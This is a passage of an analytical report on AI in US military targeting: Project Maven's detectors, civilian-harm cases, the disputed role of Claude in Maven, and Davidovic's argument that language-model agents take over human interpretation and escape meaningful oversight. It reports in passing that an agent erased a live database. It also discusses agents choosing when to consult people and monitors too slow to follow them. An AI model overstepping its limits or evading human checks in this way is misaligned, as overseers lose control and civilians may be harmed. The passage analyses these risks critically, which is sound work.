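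Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities." His administration loosened the requirement that strikes there be approved only with near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and it let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the harm from each one, with or without a detector.

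Not every strike in the second period used Maven, either. The operators in Somalia disconnected it at first, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. It is also unclear how well the detectors suited the local scenery. Shabibi, following Manson, writes that Maven's models were first trained on thousands of hours of drone video from Somalia, while Government Executive's 2017 account describes training video from the Middle East. The two accounts may refer to different models.

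Reports for the last year of the comparison may have been collected differently from the earlier ones. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* says that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information from before 2019.

US government figures can't settle the matter. The Intercept (2020) reports that by February 2020, US Africa Command had acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in one strike in April 2018. The gap between that count and Airwars' is much wider than the gap between the two periods. The command has announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia in 2026, but it stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025 (DeCamp, 2026).

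Shabibi concludes only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that, but they don't rule out a benefit that the looser rules outweighed. Maven could also have contributed to civilian deaths by adding strikes, since the project aimed to find more targets faster, even if it made no individual strike more dangerous. To separate these effects, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules.

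### Barisha and al-Rawi

Single strikes show more clearly where a detector enters the process. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most surveillance was focused on the compound. About 300 meters away, a man named Barakat and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Shabibi reports that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

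The US military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. It opened a second review after an investigation by the broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. Maven's part in the strike became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

If Barakat's account is right, the detector correctly found a vehicle, and the mistake was to treat that vehicle as a threat. A label such as "vehicle" doesn't show who is inside or where they are going. But without the detection, the commander might never have known about the vehicle. The ability that exposed a man hiding in the bushes in Somalia may have drawn fire onto three farm workers in Syria, so better detection doesn't protect civilians unless the decision about what counts as a threat is also sound.

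In the second case, the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of February 2–3, 2024. One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who, his family says, was standing a few meters away. That month Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said.

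The military later accepted that it had unintentionally killed al-Rawi, and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had contributed to the error, a spokesperson said there was "no indication" of AI at any point in the targeting process. The spokesperson then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

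The second answer undermines the first, because finding no sign of a detector means little if nobody recorded whether one was involved. Moore's statement doesn't settle the question either, since she was describing the whole set of strikes. Even if Maven picked out the car, al-Rawi may have died because someone failed to see him or misjudged the blast, which would not be a detector's error.

The lack of records extends beyond this case. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of the military's assessments of civilian harm and says none looked into the technology used to select the target. If investigators don't ask whether a detector was involved, their findings can't help anyone correct the detector.

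### The job a detector takes over

A detector is close to the older software on the first two of the four questions, because it outputs a label and a score in response to a fixed question.

A reviewer can catch some of a detector's mistakes more easily than others. When the detector labels a fuel tanker as a launcher, an analyst can often reject the label within seconds if the picture is sharp enough. But to find launchers the detector missed, someone has to search the pictures it didn't flag, which is the work it was supposed to save.

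Developers can state an image detector's error rate in advance for conditions like those in their tests. If the landscape is new or the enemy has changed its camouflage, they can only estimate the error rate until someone labels new pictures.

The detector also differs from the weaponeer's program in the human work it replaces. People used to watch the video and decide which objects deserved a second look, and the software now makes much of that first selection. This difference in function appeared years before language models did. Pierson wants to go further and make machine detection the default, with people responsible for judgment and decisions.

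The detector's job is narrow, however, because people fix the list of labels beforehand. If "ambulance" isn't on the list, the detector may label an ambulance as a truck or leave it unmarked. It cannot infer that the vehicle is probably going to a hospital.

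## What language models do in the Maven Smart System

An image detector can label an object as a truck and give a confidence score for that label, but someone still has to connect the truck with last week's reports and decide whether it matters. A language model can try to make that connection. Public accounts differ on whether US staffs relied on a language model for such work in the Iran war, and they often don't make clear whether "Maven" means the image detectors, the whole platform or the language models within it.

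### From a yellow box to a strike

The platform's main screen is a map. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024 and draws on significantly more now. A targeting staff might need sources such as drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. Before the platform existed, analysts consulted separate systems and sometimes worked from printouts. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said that getting from a target to a strike took eight or nine systems. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes a looser count of "six, eight, ten."

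Suppose a detector finds a truck-mounted radar in a drone's video. A yellow box appears around it, and the operator checks the label. According to Kevin Baker's essay in Artificial Bureaucracy, three clicks then make the detection formal and send it into the targeting process. The screen he describes can then look like a project management board, where the radar's entry moves from left to right through a column for each stage.

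The platform also ranks the aircraft and other forces that could attack the radar. The operator can compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. After an officer picks one, the platform either sends the target package to another officer for approval or moves it to execution, depending on the user. The second route may still include human approval, since the officer who made the selection may have the authority to order the strike. Users can then watch the result on the same screen.

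CSIS attributes the ranking to a "recommendation algorithm" but doesn't give its formula. A simple rule could produce such a ranking. Suppose one aircraft is 5 minutes away but lacks the fuel to get home. A second is 8 minutes away with 10 minutes of fuel to spare, and a third is 12 minutes away with 40 to spare. If the rule drops any aircraft that can't return and sorts the rest by arrival time, the second aircraft comes first. If the rule also requires a 15-minute fuel reserve, only the third remains. A reviewer who knows the rule can see at once why the answer changed.

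### What the language models added

Most of this sequence worked before Maven included Claude. The 18th Airborne Corps was running large targeting exercises on the platform in 2023 and early 2024. Defense One notes that the parts of Maven that combine data and assess damage are older than any large language model.

Maven gets its language models through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects them to a customer's data and software. Baker dates AIP's arrival in Maven to late 2024. Palantir had demonstrated a military version of AIP in 2023, and in November 2024 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude onto classified networks through the platform. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on those networks.

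CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documentation that describes several tools built on language models. One, Maven Threads, lets users work with documents they upload. An analyst could load forty reports on an early-warning radar and ask when the radar last transmitted. Software of this kind typically searches the documents for relevant passages and gives those passages to the model along with the question. The model then writes an answer, which can be wrong if the search missed a passage or the model misread one.

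Maven Agent Studio provides assistants that can use an organization's information and tools. For example, an assistant with access to a map and a database could look up a site, find the latest detections near it and combine the results in a paragraph. The documentation describes the assistants as interactive, but that alone doesn't establish how many steps they take on their own.

With Maven Logic, users can build functions around a language model without writing code. A staff could build one that reads each field report and labels the site it mentions "active" or "inactive". Users could then sort a table by these labels like any other data, even though the model inferred them from prose. The older target databases also stored judgments as data, but a person made each one, whereas a function built in Logic could produce thousands in an afternoon.

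Logic also makes it hard to tell from a list of features what the language models do, because a staff could use it to build a function that ranks targets even if no product description includes one.

The platform also has a library of disclosure policies, which uses a language model to help staff work out what intelligence they may share with allies. This work is slow and bureaucratic, and has little to do with choosing targets.

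Palantir's demonstrations show more than the documentation describes. The 2023 video, which illustrated features planned at the time, shows an analyst asking an assistant about conditions on a battlefield, receiving proposed courses of action and using the same screen to advance parts of the plan. In a March 2026 blog post, Palantir described an assistant that took in detections from drone sensors and recommended next steps. Other software had already made those detections, so the language model didn't have to find anything in the pictures.

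Sean Batir, who was Maven's chief technology officer at NGA until 2025, gave Katrina Manson a similar account for her book on Maven. He said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action, and look for patterns over time in thousands of detections. Batir was in a good position to know what the models could do, but his account doesn't establish how often staffs used them this way or how well it worked.

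### Conflicting accounts of Claude's role

During the war, the *Washington Post*, as quoted by Defense One, reported that AI tools were helping to "gather intelligence, pick targets, plan bombing missions and assess battle damage." Other press reports said that Maven with Claude suggested targets, ranked them and gave their coordinates. A defense official separately described giving a generative model a list of targets and asking it to prioritize them.

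Baker rejects much of this. He writes that neither Claude nor any other language model detects targets, processes radar, combines sensor data or pairs weapons with targets. Joshi has a similar view. According to Defense One's summary, he says Claude helps synchronize Maven's other modules and doesn't directly recommend targets.

Palantir also denies that AI chooses what to strike. In *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026), the company's chief technology officer says people jump to the idea of "AI picking the targets," but "That's not what's happening." *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) gives the most modest description of Claude's role, saying that the Pentagon used it through Maven to analyze intelligence data.

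| Account | The language model's role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports during the war | Part of a system that suggested and ranked targets and gave coordinates | Reporters' sources |
| Defense official | Sets priorities in a list that people supply | A position inside the department |
| Batir | Can help interpret intent and develop courses of action | Senior technical job on Maven until 2025 |
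| Baker, in Artificial Bureaucracy | Summarizes documents and answers queries | Public demonstrations, conferences and training material |
| Joshi, in Defense One | Coordinates other modules | Not stated |
| Sankar, in Stan | AI in general doesn't pick targets | Knowledge of the product, which his company sells |

Baker and the defense official could both be right, because "ranking" can mean ranking the weapons available for a single target or ranking targets against each other. Baker says that language models don't pair weapons with targets, but he doesn't say whether they set priorities among targets. He also accepts that they answer queries, which could include a question about which target to hit first.

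Similarly, when an operator asks where the radar is, a language model can give the coordinates without locating anything, by repeating a position that an analyst measured or a database holds. It could still copy the position incorrectly, and a change of one in the third decimal place of a latitude moves the point by about 111 meters. A reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the answer with the original record.

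Reports about "Maven" may not be about a language model. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school in Minab as a target. That recommendation could have come from a database search, a ranking formula, a language model or some combination. The Pentagon hasn't published its inquiry, and AI's role in the strike remains unresolved.

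Joshi's account is harder to reconcile with the press reports. If Claude only coordinated other software, the rankings must have come from somewhere else. But coordinating can involve many choices. If an officer asks an assistant which air defense sites matter most, the assistant may have to choose which databases to search, how to word the searches and which results to show. It could leave a site off the list even if no other module ranked that site low.

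Baker acknowledges "real limits" to what a civilian can know about the system. His evidence is strongest on detection and weapon pairing, since those functions existed before the language models did. It is weaker on how staffs used the models on classified networks in 2026, which no public demonstration could show. Sankar knows far more about the software, but he has a commercial reason to play down its role. Denying "picking" is also convenient for him, because a commander who approves targets from a list shortened by a model still picks them.

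The evidence varies by function. Palantir's documentation covers questions about documents, assistants, custom functions and the policy library. Press reports and an official's description support the ranking of targets, but don't establish how many real strikes depended on it. The evidence for recommended courses of action consists of demonstrations and Batir's account of what the models can do. No good public evidence shows that a language model detected targets in imagery or matched weapons to targets. Some staffs probably asked Claude to help set priorities, since the tools made it easy and the official described that use.

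### A fivefold gain on top of a tenfold one

In Manson's book, an anonymous NGA official says that language models increase targeting speed fivefold, on top of a tenfold increase from computer vision. This is the main public estimate of what language models add.

CSIS's summary of the official's claim could mean that the two gains multiply or that they add. If they multiply, the total gain is fifty times, and a job that once took 50 hours would take five with computer vision alone and one with language models as well. If they add up to fifteen times, the same job would take 3 hours and 20 minutes with both.

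Even if a language model did its share of the work instantly, it could cut five hours to one only if that share had taken four of the five hours. Everything else, including human checks, legal review and the commander's decision, would have to fit into the remaining hour. Reading and writing may have taken four hours. People may also have checked the results faster, or the official may have been timing only one part of the process.

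Much of the platform's speed could also come from putting the data in one place. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, recalled that people used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analyzing it. If those rough figures are close, gathering data ten times faster would cut a 100-hour job to about 13 hours, even if analysis took as long as before. A shared map and better connections between databases could account for a good part of such a gain without any language model.

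Sankar has given an even larger figure, saying that AI lets one person plan 1,000 strikes in four hours, a job that once took 50 people two weeks. He didn't separate the contribution of language models from that of the rest of the software. CSIS writes that the platform can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or the quality of judgment, but it supports this with accounts of speed and staffing and doesn't compare errors.

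### Anthropic's two restrictions

A contract dispute made Claude's place in Maven a public issue. In July 2025 the Pentagon expanded its work with Anthropic under terms that restricted the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated in 2026, the Pentagon wanted to replace those restrictions with permission for any lawful use, and Anthropic refused. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, which required its contractors to remove Claude from their defense work, and President Trump gave federal agencies six months to stop using it.

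Neither restriction, on its face, prevented the uses in dispute here. A model that summarizes reports or ranks sites isn't a fully autonomous weapon if a commander then decides. Anthropic could object to autonomous weapons and still supply a model that influenced which targets a commander saw, so the quarrel is little evidence of what Claude did in Maven.

The Pentagon had relied on two laws for the designation, and the courts reached different results. A federal judge permanently blocked the designation as illegal, according to Prior's *Federal Court Strikes Down Pentagon AI Ban* (2026). But on September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the blacklisting by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority accepted the defense secretary's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly"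 during military operations. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision.

By then, Maven no longer used Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying on September 10 that Maven had switched "months ago." He said about 90% of all classified work had moved. In early October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

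Baker had argued that replacing one language model with another is often a simple change of settings, and took this as a sign that the model "was never what mattered." The switch partly supports his argument, since Sankar says it had no operational impact. But Michael had said in the spring that connecting a new model to classified systems takes a lot of work. Baker's argument holds best when several models are already installed on the network.

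A language model's job in Maven can be important even if the model is easy to replace, because a headquarters can replace an intelligence analyst too. If someone had measured Claude's error rate on a task in Maven, the figure wouldn't apply to the new model. Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster than both. Users' preferences and a model's speed don't show which model makes fewer mistakes about a radar site.

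### Maven in late 2026

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, which customers can run on their own computers. Sankar says users who build AI applications choose the models themselves. Two staffs could therefore ask different models the same question and get different answers, so an investigator would need a record of the model and its version to reconstruct what the staff saw before a strike.

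*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that the platform grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September. The Marine Corps opened accounts to authorized personnel at every level from October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). The ceiling on Palantir's contract had already risen to nearly $1.3 billion in 2025.

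Many of those users do work unrelated to strikes. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Maven now also supports logistics, readiness and budgeting. A doubling in accounts is good evidence that the military has come to depend on the platform, but it is a poor measure of how much targeting work the language models do.

In March the deputy defense secretary ordered that Maven become a program of record by the end of the fiscal year in September. That status gives it a formal place in the budget. He also moved oversight of Maven to the Pentagon's digital and AI office. Newsroom America reports that the department renamed that office the Super Intelligence Office in November.

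The uses in targeting may also be expanding. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* says that Central Command tightened its procedures after the Minab strike and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a check could help if it compares a target file with new imagery or an independent source, rather than with the database that supplied the file.

A shortage of secure computers may slow some of this work. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the conference Harper covered that computing power is one of the department's biggest challenges. The department can't train models on classified data in commercial data centers, which limits how far it can adapt them to its own reports.

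### Summarizing, ranking and recommending

The four questions used for the older tools give different answers for different uses of the same language model.

| Job | Fixed or open question? | What comes out | Can a reviewer check it in time? | Can anyone state the error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | Open, but limited to the documents supplied | Facts, plus a judgment about what to leave out | Statements, yes; omissions, only by reading the reports | For factual errors, after tests on similar reports |
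| Ranking targets | Open, unless people set the criteria and weights | A judgment in the form of a list | Only if the criteria are explicit | Only as disagreement with chosen experts |
| Recommending an action | Open | A judgment about what to do | Only by working through the alternatives | Not in any general form |

Suppose a language model reduces forty reports on the early-warning radar to ten statements, with a reference for each. A reviewer who needs a minute to check each reference will finish in ten minutes. But to find out whether the summary omits a report of a clinic next door, the reviewer has to read all forty reports, which takes four hours at six minutes each. Testers can measure how often the model misstates a fact by giving it reports whose contents they already know. They can test for omissions too, if experts first agree on what a good summary must include.

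Ranking is easier to check when people set the weights. Suppose the staff score each target from 0 to 10 for importance to the air defenses and for urgency, based on how soon it might move. The radar gets 8 and 3, and a mobile launcher gets 5 and 9. If importance counts for 60% and urgency for 40%, the launcher ranks first, by 6.6 to 6.0. If importance counts for 70%, the radar ranks first, by 6.5 to 6.2. An officer can see that the order depends on the weights and can dispute the weights.

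If the officer instead asks a language model to rank the two "by priority," the model must make that trade-off itself. It can give a reason for its choice, but the reason may not show how much weight it gave each factor or what would have reversed the order. Longer lists are harder to review, since 20 targets make 190 pairs that a reviewer might want to compare. Testers can measure only how often the model agrees with experienced officers.

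A recommendation to strike the radar tonight combines the summary and the ranking with a view about whether to strike, wait for better intelligence or achieve the commander's goal some other way. A reviewer has to consider options the model may not have mentioned. Afterward, the staff can learn whether the bomb hit the radar, but not what would have happened if they had waited.

An operator can make all three requests in the same chat window. The ten-minute check that worked for the first answer won't work for the third, but the screen shows no warning of this.

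## The argument that language models take over interpretation

When an officer asks a language model which of two radar sites matters more, the model makes a trade-off that used to be the officer's. Davidovic, an ethicist at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argued in April 2026 that language-model agents take over far more than that. She has in mind agents that help run a battle or combine intelligence from many sources, which the military calls data fusion. Her argument goes roughly like this:

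1. Language-model agents have initiative, interpret unstructured material such as radio transcripts, set their own sub-goals and keep a changing memory.
2. These traits make agents good at combining intelligence. They also mean that the agent settles what evidence to collect, what to trust and when to consult a person.
3. Those choices largely determine which target a force strikes, and why.
4. Human judgment does its job only if it is a key part of the explanation and justification for a strike.
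5. So when an agent combines the intelligence, the person who approves the result doesn't exercise the judgment that rules on military AI call for.

Davidovic's conclusion is about human judgment, not accuracy. She expects these agents to outperform older software, and her argument would hold even if they made fewer mistakes than people.

### The four traits

Older software stops for human input at points that people set beforehand, for example when a confidence score falls below 0.7. An agent with *initiative* can change those points. If its records show that tree shade changed the apparent color of a certain enemy vehicle last time, it could accept a lower score this time, or send another sensor to look, without consulting the operator.

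*Interpretation* lets the agent use material that has no fixed format. The agent can describe what a patrol's notes, a drone's video and a partly censored intercept show together.

To show how an agent sets *sub-goals*, Davidovic imagines a commander ordering it to "maintain air superiority over sector 7." The agent might split this order into watching the sector, identifying threats and coordinating intercepts. It might then reorder those tasks when a new aircraft appears on radar, without the commander ever seeing the task list.

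An agent's *memory* can change its answer to what looks like the same question. It might rate an area as low-threat, then raise the rating six hours later because new radar data resemble a pattern that preceded an ambush. An observer who doesn't know about the ambush can't easily tell whether the agent had better information or made a mistake.

Davidovic says that these traits displace people's "normative and epistemic authority." Normative authority is the right and power to make choices that matter morally and legally. Epistemic authority is the right and duty to form well-founded beliefs.

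Her claim about initiative is the easiest to dispute. She argues that even if programmers write an explicit rule for when to consult a person, a language model will interpret the rule. Yet she also proposes including parts of the control software that no language model interprets. For instance, ordinary code could hold back any proposed target within 500 meters of a no-strike entry until an analyst signs off. Engineers can therefore keep some decisions about when to consult a person away from the agent. Such a rule is harder to write for two conflicting prose reports, because spotting the conflict already takes interpretation.

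### Counting trucks and finding a hostage

In one of Davidovic's examples, three sources disagree about a group of vehicles. A drone's video shows four, a ground patrol reports "a small convoy," and an intercepted message requests fuel for a different number of trucks.

She suggests that a fixed fusion program would probably display the reading with the highest confidence, perhaps with a count of the other sensors that agree. The screen might show "4 vehicles, 0.9." The program can't use the word "small," so the patrol's report has no effect unless someone turns it into a number. But an analyst can immediately find out why the answer is four.

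If the intercept mentions more trucks than the drone saw, an agent could treat the disagreement as a clue. Some trucks may be under trees or may not have arrived yet, or the fuel could be for a second trip or another convoy. The agent might send a second drone and then report that more trucks are probably hiding in the woods. This is more useful than the number four, but it is only one of several explanations, and a commander who accepts it may decide to bomb the woods.

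Even matching two speed readings can involve a choice of this kind. Suppose radar measures a vehicle's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera's tracker measures it at 38. A rule that merges readings within 10 miles an hour of each other would report one vehicle, and a rule with a limit of 5 would report two. Davidovic's agent would consider each sensor's delay and viewing angle and conclude that the two sensors were probably following the same vehicle. The agent may be right more often than either rule, but nobody can look up the limit it used.

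In her other main example, a commander believes that one of several trucks is carrying a hostage and tells the agent to "figure out which one." With older systems, programmers had to anticipate such a goal before deployment. The agent can search all the available video at once. It might find that three cameras picked up a little blue, the color of the hostage's clothes, and identify the most likely truck with a probability and a reason.

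That probability depends on how the agent treats the three cameras. Suppose there are five trucks, each equally likely to hold the hostage. A camera has a 60% chance of picking up blue on the right truck and a 10% chance on any other, perhaps from a tarpaulin. (These figures are invented.) If one camera picks up blue on the third truck only, that truck is this many times as likely as each of the others:

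(0.6 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.4) = 13.5

The third truck's chance of holding the hostage is then 13.5 out of 17.5, or 77%. If the agent counts all three cameras as independent clues, it cubes the 13.5 to get about 2,460, and the chance rises to 99.8%. But three cameras that film the same tarpaulin provide little more evidence than one. A commander who sees only "third truck, 99.8%" might attack the other four trucks, even though there is a 23% chance that the hostage is in one of them.

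### Models that only summarize or answer queries

Much of a language model's work for a targeting staff is simpler. According to Vision of Humanity, a website on peace and conflict, Claude's job in Maven is to put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. A model that does only this does not send drones or set sub-goals, so only part of Davidovic's argument applies to it.

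| Choice | Query about one fact | Summary of supplied reports | Agent that combines data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which sources to use | A person or a search program | A person | The agent |
| What to leave out | Little to leave out | The model | The agent |
| Whether to collect more | A person | A person | The agent |
| When to involve a person | A person reads each answer | A person reads each summary | The agent, unless fixed code requires it |

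A summary involves interpretation, and its wording can sway a decision even if it omits nothing. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of language models in military decisions, cites psychological experiments in which people chose differently depending on whether the information stressed gains or losses. People may respond more favorably to "The bomb has a 79% chance of wrecking the radar" than to "one bomb in five will fail," though the odds are nearly the same.

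Translation can put someone on a target list, although it seems even more clerical. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, recounts an Associated Press investigation of the Israeli military's use of language models on intercepted Arabic messages. A model confused "payment" with "payload," and the error led to people being put on a target list. A person caught the mistake. Anyone who knew Arabic could have caught it by checking the original message, if they had the time and a reason to look.

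People choose the forty reports that a model summarizes, and they can go back to them. An agent that gathers evidence chooses the reports itself, so a reviewer who reads all of them may still miss what the agent never retrieved.

### Testing, monitoring and the final decision

Human judgment may enter when people design and test these agents, and Davidovic agrees that people don't have to decide at every step. But she argues that if an agent keeps changing its plan as its memory and circumstances change, neither the developer's intentions nor the commander's can explain why it proposed a particular target.

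This reply is convincing about individual strikes but less so about safety. Testers can learn how often an agent goes wrong in conditions like those of their tests without foreseeing every strike, and Davidovic herself calls for better testing. But the tests have to keep up with the models. In its AI strategy of January 9, the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) demanded the ability to deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. It also listed testing and certification among the areas where it wants to remove obstacles to rapid fielding.

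Davidovic also takes seriously the objection that people could monitor an agent while it works. But she thinks the agent would process so much material that only another AI system could keep up, and that system would have to make interpretations too. She leaves open whether it would be enough for people to oversee agents that oversee other agents.

But a reviewer can check the targets the agent proposes without following everything it does. Harper reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the Iran war. That is about 342 a day. If an analyst needed two hours to rebuild the case for each target from the original sources, the work would take 684 hours a day, or 57 analysts on 12-hour shifts, which the US military could supply. These analysts would catch many false statements in the files, but would find it harder to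 spot reports that the agent had missed. Some dynamic strikes also can't wait two hours.

Davidovic uses an analogy to answer the most intuitive objection, that a person still makes the final decision. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone who looked like the suspect was in the area and that the suspect has the same type of gun as the killer, but leaves out a video that gives the suspect an alibi. The prosecutor charges the innocent suspect in good faith. We would explain the mistake by what the officer left out, not by the prosecutor's signature on the charging papers.

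The analogy works well for decisions that go wrong because of missing evidence. It works less well when the officer hands over everything relevant, because the prosecutor's own assessment then helps explain the charge. Similarly, when a commander receives 20 proposed sites and rejects eight, the rejections explain why those eight are still standing.

Davidovic's standard also shifts. In places she requires only that human judgment be "a part of the explanation" for a strike, and the commander's choices meet that test. Elsewhere she requires it to be a key part, and the commander may fail that test because the agent chose the 20 sites. Her argument shows that approval covers less than it appears to, but not that it is always what she calls "window dressing."

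### What a staff officer offers

Human analysts also interpret evidence and decide what a commander sees. If relying on someone else's selection means that a commander isn't exercising judgment, then commanders who relied on their staffs before language models existed weren't exercising it either.

This objection does not defeat Davidovic's standard, because the standard requires human judgment, which either an analyst or a commander can supply. But if a model could do everything useful that an analyst does, it would be hard to see why human judgment mattered so much.

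A commander can ask an analyst or a model why a site is missing from the list. The model writes a new answer when asked, and that answer may not describe how it produced the list. Khlaaf says it is very hard to tell whether a model's recommendation came from bad data, its instructions or a fabrication. People also make up reasons after the fact, but a commander can check an analyst's account against her notes and ask her colleagues. An agent's log can similarly show which databases it searched and in what order, but it is less likely to show why the agent gave one report more weight than another.

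Good staff officers also raise problems that nobody asked about. Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, say that such officers "own" a problem, because their advice affects their commander's decisions and soldiers' lives. They describe two exercises with officers in July 2025 that used Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o.

In one exercise, Donovan gave a team a plan that ignored limits on resources. The players noticed the flaw after half an hour, but one of them still deferred to the system, saying, "The machine said it was okay." In the other exercise, students wrote US policy proposals for responding to a Chinese cyberattack, and neither they nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. The lead facilitator, who had seen students make the same omission before, noticed it.

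Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about situations without precedent, but they call their evidence anecdotal, and two exercises with a model from 2024 can't support such a broad claim. The facilitator also had an advantage over the model because he remembered earlier students' work. A newer model with that work in its files might have noticed the gap. The first exercise is more worrying, because a better model could make people even more willing to defer to it.

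It is also easier to judge what a human officer can be trusted with. Someone who can plan a complex operation can almost certainly read a simple map. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, uses results from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, to show that models don't follow this pattern. In all six attempts, Claude Mythos Preview solved a robotics task that takes a person 30 hours, but it failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. Nichols therefore proposes that commanders qualify agents for each task separately.

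He is enthusiastic about agents and runs dozens of them at home to buy underpriced computer hardware. But he thinks an agent can't become answerable for what happens in a position the way a person ordered there by the military does. He proposes that the commander own all of the risk.

Nichols's rule would usefully settle whom to blame. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI spreads decisions among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears." The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes that published Australian doctrine sets no standard for a commander who acts on an AI-written recommendation. But the rule wouldn't meet Davidovic's objection, because a commander can accept full responsibility for a strike without having judged the evidence behind it, just as a ship's captain is responsible for a collision that happened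 while he was asleep.

If Davidovic is right, an agent that combines intelligence has a different function from earlier targeting tools. In a shorter version of her argument, she calls such agents "categorically different" because people used to decide in advance what software should flag, trust or discard. That reason overstates the contrast with image detectors, which learn their rule from examples. Even so, a detector only labels objects, while the agent also works out what they mean together, which was the intelligence staff's job. A model that summarizes reports does part of that job, especially if nobody goes back to the originals, but a model that looks up the date of a photograph does not.

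### Plans and first deployments

Companies that sell agents also describe them as new. Scale AI says that earlier software sped up command without changing its nature, and that agents are "a definitive break from the past." Scale AI has a commercial reason to say this, but Davidovic, who has no such reason and wants limits on these agents, also considers them new.

One of the seven priority projects in the Pentagon's January strategy is Agent Network, which covers agents for battle management and decision support. Defense One (2026) took "agents" to mean foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) that can complete specific tasks on their own. The strategy set a six-month deadline for first demonstrations and put speed ahead of avoiding "imperfect alignment," where a system doesn't quite do what people intend.

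The Department of War unveiled Agent Network on June 25, with "predictive targeting" among its first uses, Perez reports for MeriTalk. The department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* says agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds." Palantir and a newer company, Lumbra, are supplying the technology. The first partners are the commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe, not Central Command, which fought the war with Iran.

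The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets." Davidovic's argument can hold even if this is true, because continuous scanning requires initiative and turning the findings into options requires interpretation.

It is unclear how much of this works yet. The announcement promised testing during development and fielding but gave no results. Davidovic also cites a $100 million prize that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in January for software that lets people direct autonomous vehicles in plain language. She finds no public evidence that a language-model agent runs Lattice, a system from the defense company Anduril that already combines data from thousands of sensors.

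Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP, who argues that some tasks are too complex for a language model because it does limited computation for each token, the word fragments it reads and writes. This is a weak reason to expect agents to fail at staff work, because an agent can write more tokens or pass a hard calculation to ordinary software such as a weaponeering program. Illia Pashkov, the founder of SINT Labs, told Defense One that he had seen agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon, but he also mentioned a company whose agent erased a live database.

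Agents are spreading faster outside targeting. Google says in *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page it sponsored on Defense One, that defense personnel have deployed more than half a million custom agents with its software on GenAI.mil, a general platform for staff. An intelligence security official told Defense One in June that governing all the department's agents would be nearly impossible.

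Some of the planned agents would fill whole staff roles. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an Army Cyber Command task force has "mapped out" a complete cyber protection team of agents, including network analysts. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) reports that, according to documents The Intercept obtained, the military also wants autonomous agents to hack its adversaries. Both plans concern computer networks rather than airstrikes.

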